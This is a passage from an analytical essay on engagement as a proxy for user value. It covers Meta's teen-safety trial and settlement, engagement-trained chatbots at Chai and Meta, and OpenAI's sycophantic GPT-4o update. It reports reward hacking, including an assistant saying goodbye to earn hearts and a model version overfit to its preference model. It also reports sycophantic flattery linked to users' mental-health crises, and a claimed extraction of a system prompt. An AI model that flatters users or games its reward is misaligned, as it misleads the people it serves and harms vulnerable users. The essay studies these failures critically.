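If he is right, this is an actual case of stranded knowledge, not just a theoretical one. Employees had figures about harm, and the executive who could have acted on them didn't see them all. We can't call his later decisions informed choices based on data that lawyers had removed. But the missing slides don't excuse the company as a whole, because its lawyers knew enough about the data to consider it dangerous. Mosseri also knew about the subject, since he had testified to Congress in December 2021 about Instagram's effects on young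 people.

### The reminder that few teenagers used

The day before that hearing, Meta published a blog post by Mosseri about new safety features, including "Take a Break", which let teenagers set a reminder to stop scrolling. Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on, but he didn't say how many had set it. An internal document put use at 1.8% of teenagers at one point. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed that figure, but said use had since "significantly improved", according to AFP's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026).

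Béjar called the feature "designed to fail", because users had to find it and turn it on (AFP's *Meta safety tools 'designed to fail', former employee tells landmark US trial* (2026)). Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, presented such tools as proof that the company had recognized the problem and tried to help. Both accounts could be true if one team built the reminder in good faith and someone else decided how many people would see it.

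Meta turned the reminder on by default in late 2024, when it introduced special accounts for teenagers. Mosseri said in court that he wished the company had fixed the problem sooner. The change shows that the remedy was technically easy, so a lack of alternatives can't explain the three-year delay. The former Meta data scientist's testimony points to worries about core metrics instead. The states pointed out that Meta made the change only after they sued in 2023. A firm making an informed choice would behave this way, since the lawsuit made it riskier to leave the reminder off. But the launch of the teen accounts was also a natural occasion to review many default settings at once, so the timing alone can't establish whether the lawsuit prompted the change.

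### The settlement

On 26 August, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta agreed to settle the claims of 47 states for about $17 billion (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Fifty-two attorneys general took part, including those of territories and the District of Columbia. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Only $12 billion is guaranteed (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026), which is about 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

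The settlement requires Meta to change how its apps work for teenagers:

- Meta must restrict access at night, set a hard cap on daily time and show prompts to pause.
- It must stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays and limit them at night.
- It must hide like and reaction counts by default, and bar certain filters that imitate cosmetic procedures.
- It must offer a chronological feed that isn't personalized.
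- Within a year, it must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy.

Several of these terms directly limit usage, which is a bigger concession than another optional reminder. The chronological feed may matter less, because teenagers have to choose it, and few chose to set reminders. The terms don't cover infinite scroll.

The remaining $5 billion or so depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions and comparable payments. If they do, Meta will pay more, extend the night-time block and tighten the daily cap. This resembles the race in Ichihashi and Kim's model, because a teenager shut out of Instagram at eleven in the evening can open TikTok. Meta may therefore be willing to give up more usage if its rivals do too. The terms would also make sense if Meta just wanted its rivals to bear the same costs.

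An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, data and internal documents to check that the company complies. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but other recommendations aren't binding. The states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public may not see any findings about how the restrictions affected usage and well-being.

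### What verdicts, settlements and memos prove

The Los Angeles jury found that the companies "knew or should reasonably have known" that their apps were dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors, according to MLex. A company that had never looked into the matter could be found negligent under that standard, so the finding doesn't establish whether the companies chose a bad proxy knowingly or by mistake.

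The punitive damages are better evidence of what the company knew. Under California law, jurors can award them only if they find clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can mean a conscious disregard for other people's safety, and when the defendant is a company, an officer, director or senior manager must be at fault. The jurors, who deliberated for more than 40 hours (Fortune (2026)), seem to have concluded that someone with authority knew of the danger and went ahead.

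But the verdict concerned danger to children in one woman's case. The jury didn't have to decide whether Meta knew that engagement was a poor guide to what most users value, or whether it kept its ranking to make money. The jury split 10 to 2 on some of the negligence questions, Daily Journal reports, and Meta's appeal could still overturn the result. The day before the verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found Meta liable under New Mexico's consumer protection law, and that case led to $942 million in damages and penalties. Misleading customers about a product's safety is a different wrong from ranking by a measure the firm knows is bad, although the same documents may be relevant to both.

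A settlement is much weaker evidence. Meta had estimated that penalties in the Oakland trial could total about $200 billion. At that figure, a 6% chance of the worst outcome would justify paying $12 billion, even before counting legal fees, the cases waiting in other states and the damage from more testimony. A company convinced of its innocence might have settled too. The new restrictions on usage complicate this calculation, but Meta hasn't published an estimate of their cost. The Oakland jury's verdict would only have been advisory, and the settlement spared Meta a ruling by the judge on what it knew.

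Internal memos come closest to recording what people thought, though they often record only their authors' views. In October 2026, a court filing revealed documents in which Meta set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to young people's declining mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, the company was also rebuffing internal efforts to study the effects on teenagers' health. Meta had argued that the documents were confidential communications with its lawyers, but the judge rejected that argument, according to an academic quoted in Heer's (2026) *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*.

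The notes are good evidence that executives wanted to weaken Haidt's influence, but they don't prove that anyone carried out the plan. One executive hoped to get a critical piece from a "Gellman", presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman, who says that nobody from Meta contacted him about Haidt. Executives could also have wanted Haidt refuted because they thought he was wrong, as some independent researchers do. The resistance to internal research is harder to explain that way, since a company confident in its product would expect the research to help.

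The plaintiffs' lawyers also choose which documents a jury sees. Mosseri complained in court about people taking "small bits from much larger documents". His complaint has some merit, because a company of Meta's size produces memos on every side of most questions. A memo is most informative when it records both a decision and the reason for it, as the "bad for the world" summary did.

### How well does each case fit a chosen proxy?

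The table applies the tests from the second section to the best-documented decisions. The grades are judgements and could change if more documents appear.

| Decision | Did the decision-makers know of the conflict? | Other plausible explanations | Fit with a chosen proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the weaker "bad for the world" demotion, 2020 | Probably | Doubts about the survey, fear of political complaints | Strong |
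| Leaving Take a Break off by default, 2021–2024 | Probably, since they had the usage figures | Worry about annoying users, slow decisions | Fairly strong |
| Ending the boost for high-quality publishers, 2020 | Partly | Crude scores, fear of political complaints | Moderate |
| Milestones for time on Instagram, 2023–2026 | Unclear | Forecasts rather than targets | Weak to moderate |
| Aims for double-digit growth in time, 2014–2015 | No good evidence that they did | Sincere belief that time reflects value | Weak |
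| Cutting time spent on Facebook, 2017–2018 | Yes, but they gave up the usage | Expected gains in retention, public criticism | Counts against it for time, but not for retention |

The "bad for the world" decision gets the highest grade because a working alternative existed, the team had measured how much it reduced usage, and the summary gave that reduction as the reason for weakening it. The main doubt is whether the posts were bad for the people reading them. If a chosen proxy is defined strictly, so that only the reader's own interests count, the grade should fall to moderate. The grade could also fall if a record of the approval meeting showed, for example, that managers distrusted the model's predictions.

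The early goals for time spent get a low grade as evidence of a knowing choice, even though they look the most damaging in court. In 2014, a product manager could easily have believed that an extra ten minutes on Instagram meant ten minutes of enjoyment. As surveys and warnings accumulated, that became harder to believe, so the same target would be stronger evidence in 2023.

In these cases, Meta never permanently accepted fewer visits for its users' sake without outside pressure. The 2018 cut was to minutes, not visits, the boost for good publishers was temporary, and the reminders became the default only after the states had sued. Meta may have done so in cases that aren't public, because lawsuits and leaks tend to expose a company's worst decisions. But it has had strong reasons to publicize any such case this year, because juries have been deciding how much it cares about its users.

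## How does user engagement get into a language model's reward?

Facebook's engineers could make provocative posts less prominent by changing the feed's ranking formula. A chatbot writes its answers instead of ranking existing ones, so engagement has to influence it through training or through the choice of which trained model to release. There are at least four routes:

| Route | What the developer does | Where an outsider would find evidence |
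|---|---|---|
| Rater instructions | Tells paid raters to prefer the more engaging of two answers | Raters' guidelines |
| Explicit feedback | Trains on users' thumbs, hearts or choices between answers | Training data |
| Predicted behavior | Trains a model to predict whether the user will continue the chat, and favors answers with high predictions | Parts of the reward and their weights |
| Launch decisions | Releases the candidate model that people use most | Test results and launch records |

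The routes overlap in practice. A developer can't wait for real users to react to every answer a model gives in training, so even thumbs and hearts usually enter the reward through a user-signal model, which predicts how a user would react. Launch decisions, by contrast, can favor engaging models even if nothing in the reward refers to engagement.

### Chai's experiments with longer chats

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) gave an early and unusually open account of how a company can train for engagement. They argued that a social chatbot exists to entertain, and that people who enjoy one will talk longer and come back.

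"Rewarding Chatbots for Real-world Engagement with Millions of Users" trained reward models on labels taken from users' behavior instead of from paid raters. One label depended on whether the conversation continued. If a chatbot gave ten responses before the user left, the first eight might count as engaging and the last two as not. Another label marked a response as bad if the user pressed the button for a new one. The paper also tested star ratings, but 84% were the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars made no clear difference to conversation length.

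The chatbot was GPT-J, a small language model that the company had trained further on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue made it dull. At each turn it wrote four responses, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, changes what users see without changing the chatbot.

In a month-long experiment, Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new users to a chatbot without a reward model or to one of three versions with one:

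| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the gap between the first two rows is unlikely to be due to chance. A plausible reason for the gap is that people also send another message when a response is wrong or confusing, whereas someone who asks for a new response has clearly rejected the old one. A company that wanted retention but trained only on continued chats would therefore have been using the wrong proxy.

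Irvine and colleagues' abstract links a rise of up to 70% in conversation length to a gain of more than 30% in retention. But in the experiment that produced the retention figure, conversations grew by only 16.8%. Conversation length also depends on more than response quality, since a one-second delay shortened conversations by about 3%. The researchers didn't test whether users were better off for talking longer or returning more often.

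A chatbot with more users gives its owner more data for predicting engagement and making the chatbot more engaging. Training the reward model on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added about 5.

More recent work predicts the reactions of individual users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses 636 million recorded reactions by 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform to train a language model. Given a user's last 150 interactions, the model predicts how that person would respond to a new item, including any comment they would write. These predictions can then provide rewards for training other models.

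### Hearts, choices and clicks

Engagement can influence a reward even when the reward is based on explicit feedback rather than the length of chats. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained candidate versions of Meta's AI assistant partly on the heart emojis that users can attach to its answers. They chose hearts partly because hearts were associated with retention. Users whose share of hearted answers was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning hearts brings users back, because people who already like an assistant may both give more hearts and return more often.

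Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict them, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the assistant, which differed only in the weight on hearts:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
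|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the trained models maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the score.

The farewells are an example of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. People often give a heart as they leave, so the reward model gave higher scores to answers that sounded like the end of a conversation. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every turn, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta's researchers had picked a signal that correlated with retention, but training on it made the assistant send people away, so it was a mistaken proxy even for a firm that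 cares only about usage.

OpenAI collects a different kind of explicit feedback by sometimes showing ChatGPT users two answers and asking which is better. The company collected such comparisons millions of times a day and trained GPT-4o on them, a method known internally as "local user preference optimization", according to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* in The Wall Street Journal (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). Versions trained heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model. Engineers kept relying on the signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. In a December 2025 memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

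A person's choice between two answers measures their satisfaction with an answer, not how much they use the product. Such choices become part of an engagement strategy if the firm selects or weights them for their effect on usage, as Meta did with hearts.

Clicks can train language models outside chat too. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Many advertisers had already run several texts with the same picture and audience. For each pair of texts, the researchers labelled the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks per view) as better. They trained a reward model on these pairs with the same Bradley-Terry method that developers use for raters' comparisons. They then trained the language model to score highly on the reward model, with penalties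 for drifting from its starting point and for writing too much.

In a ten-week experiment in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received either a model trained on clicks or one trained to imitate good advertisements. Those with the click-trained model got 6.7% more clicks per view and created 18.5% more versions of their ads.

Advertisers mostly want purchases, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that clicks are only a proxy. They used clicks because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is much noisier. This resembles the case of a firm with no better measure, except that a bad proxy would hurt Meta's paying customers, among others. The abstract nevertheless presents the extra clicks as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which would follow only if the extra visitors bought at a similar rate to the rest. *RELATE*, a 2026 paper on generating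 ads, includes the purchase rate in its reward, so the measure can be used despite the noise.

### How Meta trained its AI characters

The most detailed public account of training a chatbot for engagement is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). It describes 15 versions of the language model behind the AI characters that users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create and share. All 15 are based on Meta's Llama 3.1. Seven preceded the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed between August 2024 and March 2025. The stated goal was "improving user engagement breadth and depth for social chat LLMs".

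Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the characters during a test. Depth is the average amount of use, such as the number of messages sent, among people who used them at all:

breadth = average over all users of (days active / days in the test)

depth = total use / number of users with any use

The researchers report breadth and depth as percentage changes, or "lift", relative to a control group that still has the old model. Breadth is close to a short-term measure of retention, while depth is engagement in the narrower sense.

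Depth can mislead because it leaves out inactive people. Suppose that in a group of ten people, four each chat on two days of a week and send 20 messages, one chats on six days and sends 120, and five never chat. Breadth is 14 active days out of 70, or 20%, and depth is 200 / 5 = 40 messages. If a new model drives away two of the light users, depth rises by a third, to 160 / 3 = 53, although the group sends a fifth fewer messages. Breadth falls to 14%, so the two measures need to be read together.

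Meta began work on each new version with conversations from the previous one. It filtered these for safety and privacy, removed near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Paid annotators then ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were. Some worked from finished conversations, and others chatted with a character and judged its responses as they went. The annotators also flagged needless refusals and repetitive phrases, and rewrote poor responses.

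These rankings trained two kinds of preference model. One scores each response separately and learns with the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. The other reads both responses together and estimates the chance that the first is better. Its penalty is

loss = −[t × log sigmoid(z) + (1 − t) × log(1 − sigmoid(z))]

where z is the model's score for the pair, and t is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise.

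The user-signal models have a penalty of the same form, where z is the score for a single response and t is 1 if the user gave the signal. Nie and colleagues tried five signals: continuing within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. For example, if the model predicts a 60% chance of another message, the penalty is 0.51 if the user sends one and 0.92 if they don't.

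Training then had three stages. First, Meta generated several responses to each of a large set of recent prompts, kept the best response to each prompt if it scored above a threshold, and trained Llama to imitate those responses. Second, Meta used a short round of direct preference optimization to fix urgent problems with safety and style. Finally, Llama wrote new responses, and reinforcement learning made them more likely if the preference model that scores each response separately rated them highly.

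The team compared candidate models in offline tests and gave promising ones to a random share of users, typically 10%, for a week. It also used these user tests to choose between training methods. For instance, it switched to a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO after GRPO raised breadth by 1.52% in a test. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%. Engagement therefore influenced the annotators' rankings and the choice of training algorithm and data.

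### Why Meta kept user signals out of reinforcement learning

Meta ended up using only two of the five signals, predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up, and only to help select responses for the model to imitate. Both signals' rankings of versions largely matched the preference model's, but Nie and colleagues decided that user-signal models were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

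People often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the thumbs model learned to favor wordy answers over questions. Like the hearts in Han's experiment, thumbs-up tended to come at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The share of positive labels also varied by type of conversation, for example between romantic role-play and image requests, so a model could predict reactions by recognizing the type without judging the response. The models also relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the chat.

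The team limited the signals because they were unreliable guides for improving the product. This was a sensible technical decision, but the goal remained engagement, and none of the team's reasons was that continued chats might be bad for users. A firm can correct a mistaken proxy for engagement and still use engagement as a proxy for what users value.

The annotators' rankings were also noisy, and the annotators evidently disagreed a lot about what was engaging. In one experiment, three people judged each pair of responses. On pairs where all three agreed, a preference model trained on their judgments matched them about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a model without that training. When the test used one randomly chosen annotator's judgment for each pair, the trained model matched it only about 59% of the time, no better than the untrained one.

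### What happened to engagement

The table gives the results of Meta's week-long tests. The last two columns show how often the preference model favored the new version's responses over the previous version's, on prompts from the public and from Meta's internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on user prompts | Preferred on internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
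| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, according to the figures Nie and colleagues report. Seven improved breadth and seven improved depth. Nie and colleagues write that seven improved both, but breadth fell slightly with version 8. The gains in both measures were statistically significant for versions 10, 11, 13 and 14.

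Still, some of the gains are large. If each version replaced the one before it and every change lasted, the eight results would compound to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. That is probably too optimistic, since curiosity about a new model may fade after a week. Some of the gains also came from image features rather than the reward. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole version did. In version 10, the characters began sending pictures unasked, which Nie and colleagues call the main cause of that version's gain.

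Version 12 is the clearest failure. The preference model favored its responses on 70.7% of user prompts, the highest figure for any version, yet depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards responses that the preference model scored too highly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with a proxy for engagement as the target. They also cite the failure as a reason to keep user-signal models out of reinforcement learning, which suggests but doesn't prove that version 12's reinforcement learning had used them.

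Afterwards, the team decided that the preference model should favor a new version less than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. The evidence for that ceiling is weak, since version 11 had exceeded it and done well. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. The gap between the two sets of prompts looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 percentage points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version.

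While the models were being trained for engagement, they also improved in ways that users presumably wanted. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of responses that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. A character that stays in role is more fun to talk to, so people may have used the later versions more because they were better. This makes it harder to argue that the higher engagement must have come from manipulation.

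It's unclear from the published results how much of the increase was of that kind. Meta tracked safety, refusals, tone and formatting, but Nie and colleagues don't report measuring how users fared later, such as whether they felt lonelier, slept less, saw friends less often or regretted the time they spent. They also report no survey of overall satisfaction and no holdout lasting months. As in Kleinberg's model, we can't tell from usage alone whether people enjoyed the characters more or just found it harder to stop.

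The omission is hard to explain by ignorance of the subject, because Nie and colleagues present the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, and cite research on ChatGPT users' emotional well-being. But other people at Meta may study welfare, and the company could have unpublished results. The report is strong evidence that Meta chose engagement as the goal, but much weaker evidence that Meta knew engagement differed from what users of these characters value. Engagement counts as a chosen proxy only if both are true.

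### Picking the most popular model

Even if Meta had removed engagement from its annotators' instructions and trained on no user signals, it could still have made its characters more engaging by testing several versions on users and releasing the one they used most.

To see how strong this pressure can be, suppose a developer has eight candidate models that do equally well on every test of quality. The developer releases the one with the highest return rate, the share of users who come back. If the eight return rates are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the winner's will be on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean.

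Suppose that more flattering candidates tend to have higher return rates, with a correlation of 0.5, and that flattery and return rates are jointly normal. The winner's flattery will be 0.5 × 1.42 = 0.71 standard deviations above average. That is higher than about three quarters of candidates, although the reward contains no engagement term and nobody has tried to make the model flattering.

| Number of candidates | Average lead in return rate, in standard deviations | Average rise in flattery, in standard deviations |
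|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |

The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and the true figure could be lower, or even negative if users tire of flattery. The effect also depends on how much the candidates differ in how often they flatter users. If they do so in 10% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the winner does so in about 11.4%. If their rates are nearly identical, selection barely changes the amount of flattery.

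Measurement error also weakens the pressure toward flattery. If it accounts for half of the variance between candidates in a week-long test of return rates, the expected rise in flattery falls from 0.71 to 0.50 standard deviations. But the increases can accumulate over successive releases. If the developer builds eight new candidates around each winner, with the same spread and correlation, flattery rises by about 3.6 standard deviations over five releases without measurement error.

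A release rule meant only to prevent a loss of users still selects for whatever brings them back, even if the developer doesn't pick the most popular candidate. Han and colleagues propose using predicted hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to block releases that would please users less. In the earlier example, suppose the developer rejects every candidate with a below-average return rate and chooses at random among the rest. On average, the chosen model's return rate is then 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and its flattery is 0.40 standard deviations above.

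A developer could offset this by measuring flattery and rejecting candidates with too much of it, but only if it knows to look for flattery and has a reliable test. Otherwise the increase would be hard to trace, because the raters' guidelines and the reward model's training data might not mention engagement. The evidence would be in the records of which candidates the developer rejected.

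## Was the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 a mistake or a choice?

In April 2025, OpenAI had several candidates for the next version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model, and released the one users liked best. People complained almost immediately that it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw it.

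The company explained itself twice. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a longer account of the training and the launch decision. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, added details from more than 40 current and former employees whom The New York Times had interviewed. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously, so the main facts don't all have the same standing:

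| Fact | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy | OpenAI |
| Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI |
| Users were more likely to come back daily to the new version | Four unnamed employees |
| The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to it | One unnamed member of that team |
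| That team opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
| OpenAI went back to a March version to keep its gains in math, science and coding | The Times, without naming a source |

### From the reward to the release

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April update changed how the model used user feedback, memory of earlier chats and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It suspected the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in particular, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

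Suppose the old rewards score a balanced answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and three changes each move the comparison 0.4 points towards flattery. With any one of them, the balanced answer still leads by 0.6 points, and with any two it leads by 0.2. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. The model now learns to flatter, although engineers who tested each change separately saw nothing alarming. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI didn't give the real weights.)

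When OpenAI added the thumbs signal, it was already training GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, and some staff had warned against overusing those choices. The hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each chat may also have contributed. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the text, which included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". If the text was genuine, both the instructions and the reward encouraged the model to please users.

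Engineers made many versions of the update and picked the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. When they tested these on some users, a version known internally as HH did best. Choosing a version this way favors whatever brings users back, even if no reward measures it. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and found that it prolonged conversations and validated users too much.

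OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the hidden instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring GG, a version from late March. The rollback took about a day.

### The case for a mistake

HH looked like an improvement on the formal evidence OpenAI had before the launch. It did well on the company's tests, and users liked it. The safety checks that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the launch process. But OpenAI says some testers felt the model was slightly off. Testers probably dislike plenty of changes that users turn out to enjoy, and a company that let them veto every such change would release few updates.

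A short test was also a poor way to discover this fault. Compliments are pleasant at first, and testers see only their own chats, so they can't know that ChatGPT is calling everyone else a genius too. Once everyone had HH, people compared its answers and tried to provoke more ridiculous ones, and its praise became a joke. OpenAI similarly explained that it hadn't accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

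Such blatant flattery was also bad for business. A company that wanted to use flattery to keep people coming back would presumably have made it harder to notice. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, even though its own test had shown that people returned more often with it. The company promised to treat faults in a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

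### The case for a choice

OpenAI knew about the risk well before April. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already said that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune pointed out. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI's staff argued about a related problem in 2020, when users of Replika, an app built on the company's technology, were falling in love with its chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. He asked colleagues to look into them. One of those colleagues, Jason Kwon,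 has confirmed that this put the behavior "on our radar".

The people whose job was to judge the model's tone then made the right objection. If the three employees' account of the Slack channel is right, they also specifically called the model sycophantic. OpenAI could easily have held HH back, because GG was already running. Doing so would only have delayed HH's improvements, including more frequent return visits, by a few weeks.

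On this reading, the lack of a sycophancy test doesn't excuse the launch, because OpenAI decided what to measure. It had tracked ChatGPT use by the hour, day, week and month since early 2023, but two years later it still hadn't finished a test for sycophancy, which its own rules prohibited. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also cites a Financial Times report, from about two weeks before the launch, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. That report is also consistent with an honest oversight, since testers miss more when they are rushed.

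### What did the people who approved HH believe?

OpenAI wrote that nobody had "explicitly flagged" sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees described a channel for discussing it. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion stayed out of the formal test reports, or if managers heard only that something was wrong with the tone. The release would then be partly a case of knowledge not reaching the people who made the decision, like the slides that Instagram's head says he never saw.

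The update can't have been entirely a mistake, because OpenAI acknowledges weighing the testers' doubts against the metrics. Neither the company nor the Times has identified who made the decision or what they had read. The decision-makers most likely trusted users' enthusiasm more than their colleagues' discomfort. That was careless, given how much the company knew about sycophancy in general. But no public evidence establishes that they understood the update to be worse for users and released it because it was profitable, which is what a chosen proxy would require. They did clearly choose to follow the metrics when metrics and judgment conflicted.

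The quick rollback is weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems. By Sunday, HH was embarrassing OpenAI, so withdrawing it was good for the company as well as its users, much like Google's decision to show fewer ads on phones. OpenAI's choice of a replacement is better evidence of its intentions.

### Going back to a model that also flattered people

OpenAI had announced GG in a single tweet on 27 March, promising better "intuition and creativity" and fewer emojis. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, noted that it had just reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers. After HH's release, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. So Altman already knew about the sycophancy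 when OpenAI made GG the default again, and the lack of a formal test no longer mattered.

OpenAI did change the hidden instructions of the version it restored, but it later acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that such changes have less effect than further training. GPT-4o stayed the default until 7 August, more than three months after the rollback. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. We can't tell how many of these crises a less flattering model would have prevented, and some began before the April update.

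This looks like an informed decision, but the reported reason for it wasn't engagement. Users also value correct math and working code, so OpenAI may have traded one user interest against another. It also had a commercial reason to keep GPT-4o. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that relying on user feedback had given daily use what one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". Without a record of the discussion, it's hard to know whether OpenAI would have kept an equally flattering version that was good at math but unpopular.

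### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. This result may overstate the improvement, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a similar score. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. A comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

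Whatever its flaws, the score was a usable measure of sycophancy, and OpenAI had it by August at the latest. After that, the lack of a better measure couldn't explain a decision to accept more flattery.

Many users didn't want GPT-5, and some found it cold. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question". The company said its internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, according to Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*.

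Short-term feedback doesn't explain this reversal as easily as it explains HH. These people had used GPT-4o for months and were willing to pay at least $20 a month to keep it. In Kleinberg's terms, their reflective selves may have wanted it as much as their impulsive ones did. But people who depend on a chatbot may also be poor judges of its effect on them.

In late October, Altman said that GPT-4o was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. This was an informed decision, not a factual mistake. OpenAI kept offering a product that many people loved and that hurt a minority, and doing so kept subscribers from leaving. Both respect for adults' choices and the wish to retain customers favored this decision, so we can't separate the two motives.

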